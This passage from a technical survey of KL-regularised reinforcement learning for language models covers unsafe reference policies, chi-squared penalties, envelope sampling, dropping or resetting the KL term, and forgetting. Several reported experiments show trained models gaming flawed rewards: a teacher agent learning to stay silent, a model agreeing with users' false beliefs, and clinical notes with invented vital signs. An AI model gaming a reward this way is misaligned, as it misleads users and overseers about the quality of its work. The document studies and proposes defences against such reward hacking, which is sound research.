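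This example seems closer to practice than the heavy-tailed theorem. Reward models are trained on few very unusual texts, so their errors are probably largest on such texts. They may also miss the same problems as the labelers.

### References that are unsure

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question the assumption made so far that the reference model is safe, because it only imitates the people whose behaviour developers trust. Suppose those people would never take a certain action, but the reference model gives it a probability of 0.001. A policy identical to the reference model has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite divergence from the people. Imitation training does not remove this small probability, since it mainly penalises a model for giving too little probability to what people did, and giving a little to something they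 would never do barely increases the training loss.

Cohen and colleagues prove that these leftovers are a serious weakness even in an ideal imitator. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its shortest program. Given any hypothesis about the people and an event that has not yet happened, another hypothesis predicts the same behaviour until that event, and afterwards predicts that the people will switch to maximising the reward. Its program needs Δ extra bits to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

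The two hypotheses have made identical predictions about all the data, so the data cannot change the ratio of their weights. When the event happens, the imitator still gives the reward-maximising policy at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability. A trained agent can therefore switch to that policy with a total KL divergence of at most about Δ bits, including everything it does afterwards. If Δ is 30, this is about 21 nats.

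More training data helps very little. As more events occur in the data, the simplest event that has not yet happened takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still keep encountering road conditions that the data do not contain.

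Cohen and colleagues had a language model play a teacher in a 256-token conversation. Base Mixtral 8x7B was the reference and also wrote the student's replies. The reward measured how positive the sentiment of those replies was, from 0 to 1. The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty, so they built a network that cannot exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, then discarded one 10-nat agent that had learned little.

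With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the sentiment classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the reference model predicted more silence. The 10-nat agents did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat one in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat one in 85%.

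If a policy always behaves in one way and its KL divergence from the reference is 10 nats, the reference must behave that way in at least one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. When they made the conversations longer without changing the total KL budget, empty replies became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10 nats, even though the divergence per token fell. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

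The experiment supports the claim that a policy can incur a large KL penalty once and then follow a simple pattern with little further penalty. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, because language models tend to continue any repetition in their context. The silence could persist for that reason, and not because the model remains uncertain about its teachers. The theorem is also about an imitator that nobody can compute, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not test the theorem's assumption that reward-maximising policies are simple to describe.

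Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still plausible hypothesis about people's behavior assigns to it. Suppose two plausible hypotheses give action A probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, and action B 0.3 and 0.6. The pessimistic reference gives A 0.4 and B 0.3, and the remaining 0.3 is the probability of asking a person for help. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a policy's divergence from this reference is never smaller than its divergence from people's actual behavior, and an action that people would never take gets probability zero and an infinite penalty. No one yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible.

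### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

Another approach keeps the reference and changes the penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π||π0) = ½ · Σ π0(y) · ( π(y)/π0(y) − 1 )².

The chi-squared penalty is equivalent to penalizing the average of π/π0 over π, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. The two hardly differ for common outcomes. If π makes a fair coin always land heads, the KL divergence is 0.69 nats and the chi-squared divergence, defined with a factor of 1/2, is 0.5. If π makes a one-in-a-million outcome certain, they are 13.8 nats and 500,000. If π produces that outcome in 1% of answers, they are 0.08 nats and 50.

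Chi-squared divergence fits the problem because it bounds how much a reward model's error can grow. Let e be the error of the reward model on an answer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy's average error satisfies

E_π[ |e| ] = E_π0[ (π/π0) · |e| ] ≤ √( 1 + 2χ² ) · √( E_π0[e²] ).

The last factor is the typical error on the reference model's own answers, which preference data can keep small. Suppose this error is 0.1 and comes entirely from one answer that the reference model writes one time in a million and the reward model overrates by 100. A policy that writes this answer 1% of the time has an average error of 1, ten times the typical error. Its KL divergence is only 0.08, which gives no indication of this increase, while its chi-squared divergence of 50 allows the error to grow by a factor of up to √101, or about 10.

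If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under KL-control can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β), while the optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty can multiply it by only about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 22,026 and 11.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method called χPO, which replaces the term log(π/π0) in DPO with π/π0 + log(π/π0) and clips very large values. They keep the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to zero, which invalidates the DPO derivation.

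They illustrate the advantage with a case where the data are too scarce to identify the best answer. The numbers below are for one version of this case, with β = 0.1. Two rare answers each have a reference probability of 0.5%, and neither appears in the data. One is truly worth 1 and the other 0, but the fitted reward model swaps these values. It correctly scores a safe answer at 0.5 and the remaining answers at 0.

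| | Safe answer | Overrated answer | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO optimum | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| χPO optimum | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

DPO ends up worse than the reference. Raising β to 0.2 brings its reward to 0.42, so part of the problem is a badly chosen β. But Huang and colleagues also construct a more complicated case in which no choice of β fixes DPO. They prove that χPO needs only enough data to cover the good policy it is compared with, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover every policy that training might produce. The proof assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. For arbitrary preferences, they show that no method can have such a guarantee.

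They tested the method by training a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline, and the win rates, averaged over three runs, were:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
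| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerated bad settings far better. At the best setting for each method, however, the difference was within the margin of error. The same β also gives a stronger constraint with the chi-squared term added, and the χPO models did stay closer to the reference. A developer who tunes β and stops training in time may therefore gain little from switching.

The chi-squared penalty also limits how much training can increase rare behaviour that developers want. If the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a reward of 1 for success at β = 0.1 raises the success rate to 96% under KL-control, but to only 0.9% with χPO's penalty. This loss is hard to justify when a program can check the answers, because the reward then has few errors to protect against.

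### Correcting the reward where training will exploit it

A third remedy keeps the KL objective unchanged and repairs the reward, usually by periodically collecting new human judgements on the trained model's answers and updating the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their PPO curve that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds should add b · d · log k to the final gold score, but they did not test this.

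*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies which answers experts should label if they can label only a few. It assumes a cheap judge, usually a language model, that is nearly right but overrates some rare answers. A small sample of the reference model's typical answers will usually contain none of these, so the judge will look accurate.

Their method, envelope sampling, chooses answers according to where training might lead. It considers every reward function within a certain distance of the current judge. Each has its own tilted distribution. The envelope gives every answer the highest probability that it has under any of these distributions, and then normalises the result. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the KL-control objective is at most

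(coverage factor) · (variance of the remaining error) / (2β),

where the coverage factor is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under a possible trained model and its probability of being chosen for labelling. The envelope makes the worst case of this factor as small as possible.

In practice, one can train a model against the uncorrected judge, generate answers from it, and accept less likely answers with higher probability. Labelling all of that model's answers instead works less well when the judge overrates several kinds of answer by different amounts, because the most overrated kind then leaves few examples of the others.

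One experiment used questions in which the user states a wrong belief. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and tilting it towards the judge raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on the original model's answers, but 2.1% after 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and over 14,000 from the original model. The ratio is roughly one over the original error rate, as the theory predicts for rare mistakes.

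The other experiment was more realistic. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a judge scored how complete they were. The judge's instructions favoured notes with vital signs, such as blood pressure, even if the model had invented them. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote these instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the model was then trained with DPO against the revised judge.

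| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on the original model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope prevented the damage, but it improved quality by only 0.007 over the untrained model. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the labels and quality scores in place of physicians, so mistakes that this model misses would not show up in the experiment. The guarantee also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge, which developers usually cannot check. If the judge is wrong about something that no nearby reward function would favour, envelope samples may miss it too.

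## When the KL penalty is kept, weakened or dropped

A program can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code passes its tests. When developers began training models with rewards from these checks instead of a learned reward model, some kept the KL penalty and others set β to zero.

The main reason for the penalty is weaker when a checker supplies the reward, because a checker does not become unreliable on unfamiliar text the way a reward model does. The reference model may also lack behaviour that developers want, such as long reasoning in which the model goes back and corrects itself.

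Even a small KL penalty can cancel the reward for a correct answer when answers are long. At β = 0.001, a KL divergence of 0.1 nats per token over 10,000 tokens adds up to 1,000 nats and a penalty of 1, which equals the whole reward. In theory, turning a 1% success rate on a problem into certainty takes only 4.6 nats, a penalty of about 0.005. But a network does not learn each problem separately. It probably learns a general way of reasoning, which changes tokens throughout its answers.

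### The case for dropping it

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the KL term in *DAPO*. They considered the restriction unnecessary because a model can move far from its starting point as it learns long reasoning. This argument is incomplete because a large movement shows that a penalty would hinder this learning, but not that removing it does no harm.

"DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale" reports training the base model Qwen2.5-32B without a KL penalty to 50% accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model with twice as many training steps, and an initial GRPO run in the DAPO work reached 30%. The paper lists the gains from five changes, the largest being 8 points from discarding problems that the model always or never solves. Removing the KL term is not one of the five, so the result shows that training can succeed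 without a penalty, but not that dropping it helps.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give three reasons for setting β to zero. A rule-based checker removes the concern that the reward will be inaccurate on unfamiliar text, training without a reference model saves memory and computation, and the results may be better. They kept β at zero throughout and trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 27 hours on eight GPUs, after which it scored 43.3% on the same AIME problems.

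Their results also show that a reference model can perform poorly because of its prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five benchmarks when given only the question, but 7.9% when the question was put into DeepSeek's prompt template. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 38.2% without the template and 0.0% with it. Given suitable training questions, reinforcement learning brought the smaller model to about 40% with either format. With the template, a strong KL penalty would have pulled the model back towards a reference that mostly fails.

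*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model using PPO with a KL term in the loss, a KL penalty in the reward, or neither. Training with neither gave the best average accuracy on three benchmarks, and both forms of the penalty slowed learning. Training without a KL loss also did better in a smaller test with a Llama 3.1 model. The paper shows these results as curves without error margins.

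Hu and colleagues also collected new answers before every policy update. This probably made a penalty less useful, because one of its functions is to keep training stable when the answers come from an older copy of the model, as in Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a case where GRPO needed a KL term. When rewards were rare and came only at the end, GRPO's error increased during training without the penalty (β = 0), so the experiments used β = 0.04. The models were trained from scratch, with no pretrained reference, and the penalty applied to divergence from the policy that had just generated the samples. The result supports limiting each update, as PPO does, rather than staying close to an original model.

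### A weaker penalty where the reference is unsure

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) keep the penalty but reduce it at tokens where the reference model is uncertain. They trained a GPT-2 network with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum.

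Before this second stage, the network correctly added two eight-digit numbers 49% of the time. Most failures began at a few "critical tokens", where it had to copy an eighth digit into its working and often stopped after seven. A mistake there almost always made the final answer wrong, and the network's predictions were much less certain at these tokens than at the rest.

The modified penalty multiplies each token's log-ratio by

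(1 − H/H_max)^k,

where H is the entropy of the reference model's next-token probabilities and H_max is its largest possible value. The expression in brackets measures certainty. At k = 150, the value in their main experiment, a certainty of 0.999 gives a weight of 0.86, one of 0.99 gives 0.22, and one of 0.9 gives about 10⁻⁷. The model can therefore change its uncertain choices almost for free, while the penalty still protects the tokens that the reference is sure of.

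In control terms, β now depends on the state. The best next-token probabilities still have an explicit formula, but the Bellman equation is no longer linear because it contains powers of z, as it does with discounting.

The modified penalty led to higher accuracy. Under the ordinary penalty, the probability of the correct critical token often fell back to its initial level. But in a larger comparison with nine runs per setting, the advantage was slight and the error margins were wide. Performance fell sharply at k = 10,000, where even a certainty of 0.9999 gives a weight of only 0.37, so the penalty on confident tokens was probably useful.

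The ordinary penalty in this comparison was also very strong, with a coefficient of 5 and a reward of at most 1. If both terms are on the same scale, the KL-control optimum would raise a 49% success rate to only 54%. A lower coefficient might have helped as much as the new weights, but the comparison did not test one.

### Resetting the reference

Moving the reference policy is another way to weaken the penalty. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe ProRL, NVIDIA's version of this approach. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

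They kept a penalty with β = 0.0001. They argued that the case for dropping it often applies to base models, whereas their starting model could already write coherent reasoning. They also wanted to prevent entropy collapse, in which a model's answers become so alike that GRPO has little to compare. Entropy fell quickly with plain GRPO at β = 0, and the small penalty slowed the fall. Raising the upper limit on PPO's probability ratio also helped.

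The visible effect of such a small coefficient is surprising, since 100 nats of divergence reduce the reward by only 0.01. The k3 estimate in the loss may partly explain the effect, because its gradient is very steep at tokens that the model has almost stopped using.

As training continued, the KL term could come to dominate the loss, and the updates became smaller. When progress stalled or validation scores fell, the reference was replaced with a recent copy of the model and the optimiser's stored state was cleared. Continuing the first run without a reset led to a sharp drop in scores on programming problems, while scores kept improving after a reset.

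Over eight runs, average scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on logic puzzles came from learning the required answer format. Data was also added between runs, and the reward, the number of answers per problem and the maximum length changed, so the final gains do not isolate the effect of the resets.

The tilted distribution shows what a reset does to the objective. If the first round reaches its optimum, the model is

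π₁ ∝ π0 · exp(r/β).

With π₁ as the new reference, the optimum of the second round is

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π0 · exp(2r/β).

The tilts multiply, so after k rounds the exponent is k·r/β. This is the optimum for a single round with the original reference and a coefficient of β/k. In the two-token example, where a text that ends in B earns 1 and β = 0.5, the rounds give:

| Round | Texts ending in B | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original | Equivalent β |
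|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.17 |

When the reference model is reset each round, the divergence that the program measures shrinks from round to round, while the divergence from the original model grows. This is fairly harmless with an exact checker, because the divergence from the original model can never exceed the value reached by dropping all the wrong answers, here 1.71 nats. With a flawed reward, each reset also moves the target further towards the answers that the reward wrongly favours. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 have the same target as one round at β = 0.01.

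Methods with the same optima can still give different results if training does not reach those optima. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares reference resets with a schedule that keeps the original reference and lowers the coefficient to β/i in round i, which gives the same optimum in every round. The schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than resets. The paper attributes the advantage of resets to keeping the policy near the region where the reward model was accurate in the previous round. The experiment used a learned reward model, so the result may not carry over to checkable rewards.

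### Forgetting

The penalty can also protect skills that the new reward does not measure. Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn a new task, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Dymetman warns that training at β = 0 can cause this. But the model starts as the base model and learns from its own samples, which may keep it close to the base model without a penalty.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL term. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared performance on the new task with performance on unrelated older tasks.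 Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

They looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under both methods and settled on the forward divergence KL(π0||π), measured on prompts from the new task. To test it thoroughly, they used a small image classifier that had learned to recognise clothing and handwritten digits. The new task was to label each digit image with any digit of the same parity, so many different policies were equally correct. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothing.

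| Measure of change in the classifier | R² for predicting forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Changes in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

For the language models, the R² for forward KL was 0.71. Lambert quotes the higher figure when describing the general result, but it applies only to the classifier.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran an intervention, which gives stronger evidence than these correlations. They calculated which correct labels were closest to the classifier's original predictions, then trained it on those labels with supervised learning. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the advantage seems to come from where the model ends up rather than from the algorithm. On the chemistry task, methods that learned from the model's own samples also stayed closer to the original model, whether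 or not they used incorrect answers.

The earlier question with two correct answers, to which the reference gives probabilities of 10% and 2%, shows why. Keeping both in their original ratio and dropping all other answers gives a reverse KL divergence of 2.12 nats. Supervised training on examples that all show the second answer leads to 3.91 nats. Reinforcement learning favours the first answer, so it ends near 2.12 nats.

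Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy gradients converge to the perfect policy with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the starting policy. The proof requires nearly exact optimisation at every step and a family of policies with a particular geometry, which neural networks generally lack. In the example, ordinary gradient steps made one of the two answers about 100 times as likely as the other. An always-correct policy with a ratio of 100 has a divergence of only 2.26 nats, which is close to the minimum, although the policy has lost most of its variety. The theorem also concerns reverse KL, while the best predictor of forgetting was forward KL.

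Hu and colleagues' results fit the claim that reinforcement learning can preserve old skills without a KL penalty. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.3% for the base model.

Later evidence is more mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found smaller divergences and less forgetting with GRPO than with supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and some models with a larger divergence forgot less. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on GSM8K with a wide range of settings and found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as the divergence grew, though they fell less in larger models.

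Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, directly dispute the idea that reinforcement learning resists forgetting. They argue that earlier tests used old datasets, which the models may have seen in pretraining, or very narrow tasks. They trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The averages for their 4-billion-parameter model were:

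| Method | Accuracy just after learning each task | Accuracy after all five | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO without KL | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO, a later variant without KL | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| Their method, CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

Reinforcement learning clearly forgets in this test, so it is not immune, but it forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, which is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison. Luo and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty brings no consistent gain in final accuracy across their three model sizes. For this model, however, the penalty reduced forgetting by 4.4 points and lowered initial accuracy by only 0.7. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports a modest effect.

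Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the usual penalty measures divergence on prompts from the current task, while forgetting depends on behaviour on earlier ones. They prove that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

(range of the reward) · √(KL/2),

where KL is the average forward divergence of whole answers to that task's prompts. A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the change to a tenth of the range, while at 2 nats the bound guarantees nothing. A penalty on new prompts controls this quantity only if the old and new prompts are similar enough.

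Old prompts are often unavailable, so CPO restricts the network's weights instead. After each task, it penalises further changes to the weights that moved most. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%. Divergence on earlier tasks was also much lower with CPO than with GSPO.

### Published recipes

Published recipes for training with checkable rewards still differ on whether to keep the KL term. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long answers, removes it, following DAPO. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) keeps it, although it trains base models, where NVIDIA's researchers thought the case for removal was stronger. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept its KL term and corrected the gradient. In 2026, *Target Policy Optimization* used a KL coefficient of 0.001 for GSM8K, and Luo and colleagues ran GRPO both with and without a KL penalty.

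Most of these are research models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how companies train their largest models. According to the 2025 *DAPO* paper, OpenAI concealed key training details in its post on o1, as did DeepSeek in its report on R1.

Even published coefficients are hard to compare. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the balance between reward and penalty in the same way as multiplying β by that standard deviation. When rewards are 1 or 0, the standard deviation is about 0.5 on a problem the model solves half the time and 0.1 on one it solves 1% of the time, so a coefficient of 0.001 acts like 0.0005 on the first problem and 0.0001 on the second.
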